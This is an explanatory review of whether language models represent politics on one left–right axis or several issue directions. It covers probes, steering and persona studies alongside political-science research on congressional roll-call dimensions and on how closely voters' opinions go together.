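# One left–right axis or many issue dimensions in language models' political representations

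## What does it mean to say a model has a political axis?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, some of which vary with the text's politics, so a simple formula applied to them can often distinguish a liberal passage from a conservative one. Researchers speak of a political axis, or political direction, when the formula places texts in order along a straight line from one political pole to the other. They disagree about how many such axes a model has. People often place views on taxes, abortion, war and immigration on a single left–right scale, but someone can be left-wing on one issue and right-wing on another, so a model trained on arguments about all of them might represent them on one axis or several.

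A model might place political statements on one left–right scale or on separate scales for different issues. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Mistral-7B the statement that taxes on the rich should go up to provide for the poor. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used the internal numbers of a version of the same model to detect a conservative slant in an essay it wrote, which said that abortion is the deliberate ending of a human life and should be illegal. Most Americans would call the tax statement left-wing and the abortion statement right-wing. If the model has one scale, the two statements sit towards opposite ends of it. If it has an economic scale and a separate moral one, their positions can't be compared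 directly. A Catholic trade unionist who agrees with both statements would be a centrist on the single scale, but with two scales she would be well to the left on economics and well to the right on abortion.

### From text to a direction

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion adjustable parameters, each list has 4,096 entries and goes through 32 processing steps, called layers, one after another. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another, so that the numbers at "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" stands for. Each layer also contains a small network that processes the numbers at every position separately. The attention heads and the network add their output to the list instead of overwriting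 it, and the running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the residual stream as a shared channel that the model's components read from and write to.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position. Researchers usually use the last token of a passage, because the activation there can carry information from all the earlier tokens. Some record the residual stream, and others record the output of single attention heads, of which Llama 2 7B has 1,024. A direction in one head's output and a direction in the residual stream belong to different spaces, so researchers must map one into the other's space before comparing them.

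Suppose a model's activations had only two entries. Each text would then be a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction would be an arrow across the sheet. If conservative texts lay towards the arrow's head and liberal ones towards its tail, each text's position along the arrow would be its political score. The score is calculated the same way with 4,096 entries, by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results. The idea that models store concepts in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list known counterexamples.

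A linear probe finds the weights from examples. The researcher collects texts with known labels, such as the party of the author or a legislator's DW-NOMINATE score (a measure of ideology estimated from recorded votes), and records the activation for each text. A fitting procedure then chooses the weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

comes as close as possible to the labels, where *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on are the entries of the activation. The test is how well the formula does on texts that played no part in the fitting. The weights, taken together, are the direction. A cruder recipe skips the fitting and subtracts the average activation of liberal texts from the average activation of conservative ones.

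When the labels are scores, studies often grade a probe by rank correlation, which measures only how closely the probe's ordering of people matches the true order. If the true order of four senators from left to right is A, B, C, D and a probe orders them A, C, B, D, the rank correlation is 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and an unrelated order gives about 0.

When the labels are two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, the usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen Republican text gets a more Republican score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. If two Republican tweets score 0.9 and 0.4 and two Democratic tweets score 0.6 and 0.1, the Republican tweet scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

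Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The directions (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, so they nearly coincide. The cosine is 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, and −1 for (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which are opposite. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so even 0.3 is far larger than chance would produce.

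How well a direction separates the parties depends on the method used to find it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, a fitted probe separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, compared with 0.715 for the difference between the parties' average activations. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. That may be right, but the gap could also appear if the model held a single political direction. Tweets also differ in topic, length and tone, and a fitted probe can adjust its weights to avoid that noise, while a difference of averages cannot.

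Steering turns the procedure round. Where a probe reads an activation, steering changes it by adding a multiple of the direction *v* while the model is writing:

new activation = old activation + *α* × *v*

The number *α* sets how strongly to steer the model and in which direction. Tam steered at layer 18 because the partisan signal had stabilised by then and enough layers remained for the change to affect the text. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for comprehensive and more equitable coverage. When steered right, it wrote of "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a real Republican congressman, apparently without any source. A related operation, ablation, removes only the part of the activation that lies along the political direction.

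### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that one direction serves all issues. The tax statement and the abortion statement then differ in subject, which the model represents separately, but their political lean lies along the same line. If so, a probe trained only on tax statements should sort arguments about a new issue, such as a ban on short-term holiday lets, almost as well as a probe trained on that issue. Steering along the tax direction should also make the model's text about holiday lets more left-wing or right-wing. Kim and colleagues argue for a general liberal–conservative direction of this kind.

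Under a rival hypothesis, each issue area has its own direction, roughly at right angles to the others. Hu and colleagues object that a single left–right axis mixes up distinct concepts, citing France's National Front, which people call far right although it favours left-leaning economic policies. They therefore extract separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions in eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and compare them by cosine similarity. If the areas are separate, an economic probe should be useful for the holiday-let ban to the extent that the model treats the ban as an economic issue, and should do no better than guessing on abortion. Steering the model on taxes should not change what it writes about abortion.

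The remaining possibility is a shared-plus-specific structure, in which each issue's direction combines a left–right component common to all issues with a component of its own. A probe trained on tax would then do better than chance on the holiday-let ban and on abortion, but worse than a probe trained on the issue being tested. Steering the model on one issue would also shift its positions on others, but less. For example, if every issue's direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the common component, and the issue-specific components are at right angles to one another, then any two issue directions have a cosine of 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Depending on the size of the common component, this structure can come arbitrarily close to either a single axis or fully separate issue directions, so the useful result is an estimate of that size.

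A single probe that works well does not show whether a model has one political axis or several issue directions. A model could have four orthogonal issue directions of equal strength, and the legislators used to train the probe could be either left-wing on all four issues or right-wing on all four. A probe trained to predict their party would do best by adding the four directions together, and the sum would have a cosine of 0.5 with each of them. It would predict party very well, and steering along it would shift text on all four issues. Tam acknowledges that a trained probe shows that a dividing line exists but cannot distinguish one political feature from a bundle of narrower ones. The labels therefore matter as much as the method, because people whose opinions all line up are poorly suited to testing whether a model represents those opinions separately.

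### Readable, used, and whose?

Whether a model has one political axis or several, saying it "has a political axis" may mean that a political scale can be read from its activations, that the model uses that scale to produce text, or that the scale represents the model's own stance. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. As Barez and colleagues point out, activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what a probe detects and what the model uses, taking a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B as their test case. They broke the model's activations into thousands of narrower features, then ranked these by how closely they aligned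 with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features found only on the probe's list flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

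A model can also use information that a probe mostly fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It found activations from which a probe could recover little about the count, but swapping those activations between images changed the model's answer. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a model ignores politics on some issue. Neither experiment concerns politics, but the same reasoning applies.

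Steering gives better but still limited evidence that a model uses a direction. If adding a vector along the direction reliably changes the politics of the output, the direction can influence the output. But the model may not rely on that direction without steering, since the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a route the model does not normally use. Ablation tests this reliance more directly by removing the direction, but a null result is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

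A model's answers may also leave out information that can be read from its activations. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B for the party of each tweet's author, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. That figure is not directly comparable with the probe's AUC of 0.945, but Tam also reports that the two parties' probe scores lie 1.94 standard deviations apart. For two equal-sized groups with bell-shaped distributions, a cut-off midway between them would sort about 83 per cent of tweets correctly, so the activations contain a good deal more information about party than the answers do.

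The easiest question to overlook is whose politics the scale describes. A model needs information about conservative views to summarise a conservative speech, but having that information doesn't make the model conservative. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on prompts that name a lawmaker, so the probes primarily detect information about other people.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative scale and a good–bad scale in Llama 3.1 8B. Without a persona prompt, the two scales were unrelated (a correlation of 0.02). When they prompted the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer the liberal pole were also nearer "good" (0.75). When they prompted it to respond as a conservative Republican, the link was about as strong in the other direction (0.79). By default, then, the model distinguished liberal words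 from conservative ones without rating either group as better.

A model can represent political vocabulary even-handedly and still favour one side when judging particular claims. The same experiments suggest that this model does have a stance of its own. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes for truth and for moral acceptability on uncontroversial statements, again with no persona, and applied them to disputed political claims. The probes classed most of the liberal claims as true or acceptable, which matched the answers the model gave when asked.

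Studies disagree about how deeply a model adopts a persona's viewpoint. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin. They found that prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on which claims the models' activations represented as true. Even further training on 300 in-character answers per figure shifted the representation of the figure's false beliefs by only about 0.05 on a scale where 0 is a typical falsehood and 1 a typical truth. By contrast, Kozlowski and colleagues found that the same disputed claim could be represented as true under one persona and untrue under another. The subject matter may account for much of this disagreement. The luminiferous ether is a settled question, and Kozlowski and colleagues also found that their probes stayed accurate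 on most uncontroversial statements whatever the persona. Personas seem to change a model's representation of truth mainly for contested political claims.

### What depends on the answer

Developers and auditors checking a model for political bias have to decide what to measure. If a model leaned left on taxes and right on immigration by the same amount, a monitor with a single left–right reading would rate it as balanced. The monitor could also miss a lean confined to foreign policy if the foreign-policy direction were at right angles to the direction it tracked.

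The people who use language models do not obviously fit one scale either. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scored the positions that users expressed in three collections of chatbot conversations and found correlations of only 0.21 to 0.36 between economic and social views. Even at 0.36, economic views account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in social views. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines neutrality separately for each prompt, so it needs no fixed axis. Among its survey respondents, the second most important axis of disagreement captured almost as much variation as the first, but this pattern is less certain because each person answered on only four issues.

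Correcting a model along one axis can also change answers that nobody meant to change. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B for the best places in the United States to move to, leftward steering produced Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle, and rightward steering produced Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa. Answers about cars and home energy were much the same either way. Removing the partisan direction did not make the model neutral. It still described Medicare for All as a step back for patient care and warned that repealing Obamacare would lead to a public health crisis. These are individual completions, not measured rates, but a conservative lean on one health-care question and a liberal lean on another are hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction Tam removed contained all of the model's political leanings.

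## How many dimensions do political scientists find among legislators?

Political scientists who count the dimensions of political disagreement have studied the US Congress especially closely because it records how each member votes. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, analysed nearly two centuries of these recorded votes, or roll calls, and found that a single axis predicts most of them. Their critics mostly accept this, but doubt that legislators' opinions are as simple as their votes suggest.

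### From votes to positions

The method rests on the spatial model of voting. Each legislator has an ideal point, the policy she most prefers, and each vote is a choice between the outcome if the bill passes and the outcome if it fails. She usually votes for the outcome closer to her ideal point. Everson, Valelly and Wiseman, in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, give the example of a legislator who wants to spend $300 billion on defence. She likes a budget less the further it is from that figure in either direction, so she prefers $250 billion to $200 billion and $400 billion to $500 billion. She could vote either way between $299 billion and $301 billion, because they are equally far from her ideal point.

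Poole and Rosenthal assume that the value, or utility, of an outcome falls with its distance *d* from the ideal point along a bell-shaped curve:

*u* = *β* × exp(−*d*²/8)

The number *β* sets how strictly votes follow distance. If *u*₁ is the utility of the "yes" outcome and *u*₀ that of the "no" outcome, the probability of a yes vote is

P(yes) = exp(*u*₁) ÷ [exp(*u*₁) + exp(*u*₀)]

If *β* is 10, a legislator at distance 1 from the "yes" outcome and 2 from the "no" outcome votes yes with probability 0.94. At distances 5 and 6, the probability is only 0.58, even though the difference in distance is the same, because both outcomes are far from what she wants. For the same reason, Ted Kennedy, a liberal senator, might have been nearly indifferent between a conservative proposal and a very conservative one.

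The cutting line is the set of points equally far from the two outcomes. The model predicts that all legislators on one side vote yes and all those on the other vote no. Legislators close to the line are almost equally likely to vote either way, so most wrong predictions should involve them.

Researchers know how legislators voted but not their positions, so they estimate the positions from the votes. Poole and Rosenthal's program for this, NOMINATE, starts from a rough map based on how often each pair of members voted the same way. It holds the legislators still and finds the outcome positions that make the actual votes most probable. Then it holds the outcomes still and moves the legislators, adjusts *β*, and repeats these steps until the positions barely change. Everson and colleagues compare the search to finding the top of a hilly field by always stepping uphill. The program uses no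 information about parties or the content of bills. Researchers interpret each axis afterwards by looking at which legislators are at each end.

NOMINATE has several versions. The 1990 study used D-NOMINATE, which lets members' positions change over their careers. Its successor, DW-NOMINATE, makes different assumptions about voting errors and gives the second axis its own weight. Voteview, the website that publishes the scores, reports that these two versions agree closely, with correlations in the House of Representatives of 0.977 on the first axis and 0.923 on the second. W-NOMINATE analyses one legislature at a time.

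A hypothetical 1940s legislature illustrates the data the program uses. It has two northern Democrats (Allen and Baker), two southern Democrats (Cole and Dunn) and two Republicans (Ellis and Ford).

| Bill | Allen | Baker | Cole | Dunn | Ellis | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Public housing | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Union rights | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
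| Voting rights | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

With the members in this order, a single cut separates the yes votes from the no votes on each of the first three bills. It falls after Dunn for the minimum wage, after Cole for housing and after Baker for unions. No single cut works for voting rights, because the only two members who voted no, Cole and Dunn, are in the middle. Any cut misclassifies at least two votes on that bill, and reordering the members cannot bring the total for all four bills below two errors. One axis therefore classifies 22 of the 24 votes correctly, or 92 per cent. A second axis, with Cole and Dunn at one end and the other four members at the other, removes both errors.

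### How much does a second axis add?

Correct classification can make a model look better than it is, since anyone who guesses that all members will vote with the majority also gets most votes right. In the example that guess gets 15 of 24. Political scientists therefore also report the proportional reduction in error, or PRE:

PRE = (votes on the losing side − wrong predictions) ÷ votes on the losing side

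The single axis in the example cuts the errors over the four bills from 9 to 2, a PRE of 0.78, but its PRE on voting rights alone is zero. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2009), in *X-Politics*, work through a real case, the Senate's 71–20 vote for the Open Housing Act of 1968. Guessing "yes" for everyone would get 20 senators wrong and be right 78 per cent of the time. Their two-dimensional map got three wrong, so it was right 97 per cent of the time, with a PRE of 17 ÷ 20, or 0.85.

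To choose the number of axes, researchers fit the model with one, then two, then three, and see how much each addition improves the fit. Poole and Rosenthal did this with more than 10 million individual choices from the roll calls of 1789 to 1985, excluding near-unanimous votes. In the House, one axis classified 83.0 per cent of choices correctly and two classified 85.2 per cent. In the Senate, one axis classified 81.3 per cent correctly, two 84.5 and three 85.5. Poole and Rosenthal judged that the Senate's third axis wasn't worth 77,479 extra parameters for a gain of one percentage point. The choice requires judgement because no theory of voting determines the right number, and a model with enough axes can fit any set of votes perfectly.

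A second axis could predict votes well on its own yet add little to the first, because both may predict the same votes. Poole and Rosenthal therefore tested each axis separately. Averaged over 99 Houses, the first axis classified 84.3 per cent of choices correctly and the second 70.8 per cent. Guessing that every legislator voted with the majority would have been right 66.7 per cent of the time. Compared with guessing, the first axis removed about half of the errors and the second about an eighth.

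Poole and Rosenthal also tested an objection by the economist Kenneth Koford, who pointed out that one axis will predict votes fairly well even when there are two. They calculated that if legislators were spread evenly over a two-dimensional disc and erred at a realistic rate, one axis would classify only 69.4 per cent of choices correctly. They concluded that Congress must be close to one-dimensional. But the calculation assumes an even spread, and members of Congress cluster into two parties.

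Poole and Rosenthal's test on the House of 1977–78 comes closest to comparing issue directions in a language model. They sorted the House's 1,540 roll calls by subject, used NOMINATE to map members' positions separately for each subject, and checked whether members who were far apart on one map were also far apart on another. The correlations between the maps were 0.88 to 0.91 for government management, social welfare and a mixed group of other domestic issues. Foreign and defence policy was somewhat more distinct, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with the other groups, but a member's domestic votes still gave a good idea of where the member stood on it.

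The fit has improved since then. McCarty and colleagues found that a single axis accounted for about 93 per cent of choices in the Congress that first met in 2007. *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) reports that two axes correctly classified 87.8 per cent of House choices and 86.1 per cent of Senate choices between 1789 and 2014. It describes the most recent Congresses in that period as nearly one-dimensional, with 90 per cent or more of choices correctly classified.

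### Race, region and the second axis

Voteview's *About the project* describes the first axis as liberal versus conservative through most of American history. The second axis reflects divisions within the parties, at different times over slavery, currency, immigrants, civil rights and lifestyle issues. According to McCarty and colleagues, one axis is enough to describe the votes except in two periods, roughly 1829–1851 and 1937–1970, when race added a second. In two shorter periods, 1815–1824 and 1851–1853, the party system was breaking down and even ten axes fitted the votes poorly.

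The mid-twentieth century is the clearest example of two-dimensional politics. A southern Democrat could support most of his party's economic programme and still oppose letting black Americans vote, while a conservative Republican could oppose the programme and support civil rights. Poole and Rosenthal computed the PRE for civil-rights votes in each House. In 1941–42 it was −0.01 with one axis, slightly worse than guessing the majority, and 0.73 with two. In 1959–60 adding the second axis raised it from 0.08 to 0.74. By 1981–82 the second axis added much less, raising the PRE from 0.50 to 0.59.

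Civil rights was splitting the Democratic Party in 1959–60, but only 8 of the House's 180 roll calls concerned it. On those eight, the second axis raised the share of votes classified correctly from 72 to 92 per cent. Across all 180, that improvement adds less than one percentage point, so someone looking only at the average could easily miss the split.

McCarty and colleagues argue that the second axis faded because the issues changed. After the civil-rights laws of the 1960s, arguments about race turned to welfare, affirmative action and subsidised housing, which divided legislators much as other arguments about redistribution did. Meanwhile, conservative Republicans replaced many southern Democrats.

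The names of the axes are also partly a matter of choice. Rotating a two-dimensional map does not change the distances between legislators, so the votes alone do not determine which way the axes should run. Poole and Rosenthal regard two readings as informative. In one, the first axis is economic and the second is regional or social. In the other, the axes are turned by 45 degrees, so that one separates liberals from conservatives and the other measures party loyalty.

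### Do parties hide the other dimensions?

Party leaders could make a legislature whose members disagree along several dimensions look one-dimensional by pressing members to vote with the party regardless of their own views, or by blocking votes on bills that would divide the party. If the leaders in the toy legislature had never allowed a vote on voting rights, a single axis would have classified all 18 remaining votes correctly, even though members would have disagreed about voting rights just as much.

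Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, cite evidence that parties help produce the stable, low-dimensional pattern in legislators' votes. Jeffery Jenkins found that this pattern disappeared in the Confederate Congress, which lacked strong parties. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that votes which look one-dimensional over a whole Congress usually need several dimensions when researchers analyse one major bill at a time.

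Aldrich and his co-authors' own argument goes further, because it doesn't assume pressure or agenda control. They simulated legislatures of 101 members in two parties and set the true number of dimensions, from 1 to 20. The parties' average positions differed on at most four of these. Members voted on 525 randomly generated bills according to their own preferences, with some random error. The researchers then ran W-NOMINATE on the results of 3,600 such simulations.

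When the parties did not differ, the program suggested few dimensions only if there really were few. When the parties' averages were about three within-party standard deviations apart, one axis fitted a legislature with fifteen true dimensions about as well as it fits the real Senate. The Senate of 1959–61, perhaps the least polarised since the war, already had a gap about that large.

An example with two issues shows why. Suppose one party's members average −2 on both issues and the other's average +2, with a standard deviation of 1 inside each party and no correlation between the issues within either party. Across the whole legislature, the two issues still have a correlation of 0.8, all of it due to party, and a single axis accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in members' positions. The calculation with an evenly filled disc could not show this because it left out the gap between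 the parties.

Aldrich and colleagues propose analysing each party separately. In their simulations, this recovered the hidden dimensions however far apart the parties were. When they did the same for the Senate from 1945 to 2010, the trend towards one dimension disappeared, and the later Senates seemed, if anything, to have slightly more dimensions than the earlier ones. They conclude that the parties have moved apart but Congress has not become simpler.

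The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. If party were the only source of structure and the rest were noise, each party on its own would also appear to have many dimensions, because noise does not line up along an axis. They consider this unlikely, since legislators hold fairly steady positions within their parties over time. Their simulations also assume that bills dividing a party come up at random, but party leaders have reasons to avoid some of these bills.

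Poole and Rosenthal had answered some of the earlier criticism. They found that Congresses that voted on a wider range of subjects were no less one-dimensional. This only partly answers the criticism about the agenda, because leaders could allow votes on many subjects and still choose bills that divide the parties. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001) tested for party pressure in *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*. They reasoned that if leaders swayed individual votes, a Democrat and a Republican with the same ideal point would vote differently, so each party would need its own cutting line. For the House from 1947 to 1998, a second line improved the fit only marginally. However, members' ideal points shifted when they switched parties, which is evidence of party discipline. A NOMINATE score therefore includes some of the effect of belonging to a party and is not a pure measure of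 conviction.

Neither answer addresses the simulations, in which nobody exerts pressure or controls the agenda. The history of civil rights is a better defence, because NOMINATE found a second axis for civil-rights votes in 1959–60, when the parties in the Senate were already about as far apart as in the simulations that hid fifteen dimensions. A gap between the parties therefore does not hide every other division, at least when an issue splits one party badly and researchers look at the votes on that issue. The roll calls show that one axis predicts votes in today's Congress very well, which Aldrich and colleagues accept. They dispute that members' opinions have only one dimension, and the roll calls do not settle that question.

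### The European Parliament

Congress has only two major parties, which may make a single axis unusually easy to find. The European Parliament has members from dozens of national parties. In *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament*, Hix, Noury and Roland (2006) applied Poole and Rosenthal's approach to all of its roll calls between 1979 and 2001. They interpreted the axes by comparing them with separate measures of the national parties' policy positions. The main axis was the left–right one familiar from domestic politics. A second, weaker axis reflected support for or opposition to European integration, together with conflict between governing and opposition parties.

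The two axes have become less distinct. *The Political Space in the European Parliament* used surveys of the Parliament's members, whose views on Europe had traditionally formed a dimension separate from left and right. In the 2014–2019 parliament, their views on economic, socio-cultural and European questions lined up more closely along a single dimension. Since these are survey answers, pressure from party leaders on the day of a vote can't be the direct cause. Europe moved closer to the left–right axis it had once cut across, as civil rights did in the United States.

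### What these scores teach a probe

Several studies of language models use DW-NOMINATE scores as labels. Kim and colleagues, for example, trained a linear probe to predict lawmakers' first-dimension scores. A probe trained on one number per lawmaker yields one direction, so the single axis is an assumption of the experiment rather than a finding.

A probe can blend separate issue directions when lawmakers' views on those issues are correlated, so the choice of lawmakers matters. Much of a probe's success with current members could come from distinguishing Democrats from Republicans, and ranking members within one party is a harder test. Southern Democrats of the 1950s would be more informative still, because their second-dimension scores reflect a disagreement with their own party that is largely absent from their first-dimension scores.

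## How closely do ordinary people's opinions on different issues go together?

A member of Congress's votes on taxes predict her votes on most other subjects well, but a voter's opinion on taxes is a much poorer guide to his other opinions. Political scientists broadly agree on this difference but disagree about why it exists. Many voters may have no settled opinions, surveys may record settled opinions badly, or voters may organise their opinions along several axes instead of one. Only the last explanation would be a human counterpart to separate issue directions in a language model.

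### Converse's comparison of politicians and voters

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse (1964) defined constraint as how well an observer could predict a person's other opinions after learning one of them. If someone opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension, the observer would guess that she is a conservative who also opposes federal aid to schools and steeply progressive income taxes. Constraint is high if such guesses are usually right. Coppock and Green (2022) still place the essay at the forefront of research on public opinion.

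Converse thought that logic accounted for little of this constraint. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget, yet Americans who favoured more welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes. Some historical combinations were odder. The Shakers, a celibate religious community that withdrew from the world and dressed plainly, loved labour-saving machines and built an early washing machine. By the 1960s the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of small-town Republicans, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

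His explanation was mainly social. A few people combine ideas into a package and argue that each part follows from the others. The package then spreads to people who come to see it as natural, and who can learn which ideas go together without learning why. Someone who pays little attention to politics may learn neither, and then her opinion on one issue will reveal little about her opinion on another.

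To test this, Converse compared 1958 congressional candidates with a national sample of that year's electorate. Both groups answered similar questions on four domestic issues (jobs, aid to education, housing, and racial discrimination in employment) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military commitments, and isolationism). The table gives his average measures of association, ignoring plus and minus signs. These measures are much like correlations.

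| Pairs compared | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The public's opinions on two domestic issues were no more closely related than candidates' opinions on a domestic and a foreign issue. The gap between the groups was even wider for some pairs of issues, such as education and housing, where the association was 0.61 among candidates and 0.12 among the public. Sometimes the associations had opposite signs. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education tended to favour engagement abroad (0.35), whereas members of the public who favoured such aid leaned slightly towards isolationism (−0.17).

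In both groups, opinions on domestic issues were less closely related to opinions on foreign issues than to each other. Poole and Rosenthal later found a similar but weaker separation between domestic and foreign issues in the House votes of 1977–78.

Opinions on school desegregation and on fair treatment for black Americans in jobs and housing broke the pattern. Their association among the public was 0.57, higher than for any other pair, while a roughly comparable pair had an association of only 0.31 among the candidates. Converse suggested that many voters answered both questions from a single feeling about black Americans as a group, while candidates also considered federal power. People who don't think in terms of left and right can therefore still hold connected opinions if the issues plainly affect the same group.

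Few of his respondents thought in those terms. In 1960 about 17 per cent of the public had a broad understanding of the difference between liberals and conservatives, and about 37 per cent were entirely vague about it. Most of the others thought the difference was between spending money and saving it.

### Noisy questions or missing opinions?

Unreliable answers also lower the correlations between issues, and these answers were very unreliable. Interviewers asked the same people the same questions three times over four years. On a typical issue, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50% would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from roll-call votes that the figure for members of Congress would be about 90%.

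Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor. He concluded that the public consisted mostly of two groups, one with fixed opinions and another that answered at random. If 30 per cent of people have fixed opinions and the other 70 per cent toss a coin, half of the coin-tossers will take the same side twice by chance, bringing the total who do so to 65 per cent. This account fitted one question almost perfectly, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The account fitted the other questions less well, and he thought that a small third group had changed their minds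 on those.

Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed the questions instead. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion, but vague wording or a moment's inattention makes each person report the wrong side 23 per cent of the time. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65, which is again thirteen in twenty. The time between interviews makes no difference either, because the underlying opinions never change. Both accounts produce the same pattern of answers, but constraint may be high if people have opinions that are badly measured, while it is impossible for people who have no opinions to connect.

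If the problem is random error, averaging answers to several questions should reduce it. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged answers to many questions in the same broad area, such as economic policy or moral issues, and found that the averages were far more stable over time than single answers.

A made-up case shows how averaging also raises the correlations between areas. Suppose that people's true economic and moral positions have a correlation of 0.6, but only 40 per cent of the variation in answers to any one question reflects those positions. The rest is random. One economic question and one moral question will then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, about the level that Converse found among the public for domestic issues. Averaging five questions in each area leaves the real variation at 0.40 but cuts the random variation from 0.60 to 0.12.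 The real share rises to 0.40 ÷ 0.52, or 77 per cent, and the correlation to 0.46. With ten questions in each area it reaches 0.52, although nobody's opinions have changed. In general, if *r* is the real share for one question, the real share for an average of *k* questions is

*kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

But averaging removes some real opinions along with the error. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, give the example of a fiscal conservative who favours generous unemployment benefits, perhaps because she was once unemployed. Her opinion about benefits is real and may be lifelong, but an average over many economic questions treats it as error. A high correlation between two averages shows that people's broad leanings go together, but not that an opinion on one specific issue predicts an opinion on another, which is what Converse was measuring.

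*Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, a recent analysis of survey questions, attributes 76 per cent of the variation in answers to real differences and 23 per cent to random error. If the 1958 questions had been that good, correcting for error would raise the public's 0.23 only to about 0.30. It would reach the candidates' 0.53 only if real differences accounted for as little as 43 per cent of the variation. The older questions may well have been that poor, but the candidates' answers must also have contained some error, so correcting both figures would leave a gap.

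The error also varies between people. The same analysis found lower-quality answers among less politically sophisticated respondents, and Converse had found that people who brought up an issue unprompted gave much more stable answers about it. But Achen found that respondents' characteristics explained little of the error.

Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes With What"*, revived Converse's side of the argument with surveys from the United States and Britain. They found stable opinions mainly among people who knew which positions go together ideologically and who agreed with their own party, a pattern that faulty questions alone would not easily produce. They estimated that on many issues only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views. Measurement error makes the public look less constrained than it is, but much of the instability seems to be real.

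### Weak ties and extra axes

Marble and Tyler argue that researchers have often confused constraint (how predictable people's opinions are) with dimensionality (the number of axes needed to describe the predictable part). Low correlations between opinions on different issues therefore do not mean that opinions have many dimensions.

If every pair among ten survey questions has a correlation of 0.2, the axis that captures the most variation accounts for 28 per cent of it, and each of the other nine accounts for 8 per cent. No second axis stands out, so these opinions are one-dimensional even though they are only weakly correlated. If five of the questions are economic and five are social, with correlations of 0.9 within each group and zero between the groups, two axes account for 46 per cent of the variation each, or 92 per cent together. These opinions need two dimensions, and each answer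 is highly predictable from the others in its group.

Marble and Tyler build the distinction into a version of the spatial model that political scientists use for roll calls. The probability that a person answers yes to a question is

P(yes) = Φ(*a* + *b*₁*g*₁ + *b*₂*g*₂ + …)

The numbers *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the person's positions on each axis. Each *b* is how much the question depends on the corresponding axis, *a* reflects how popular a yes answer is overall, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Dimensionality is the number of *g*s the model needs. Constraint is how much knowing the *g*s improves predictions over guessing the more popular answer for everyone.

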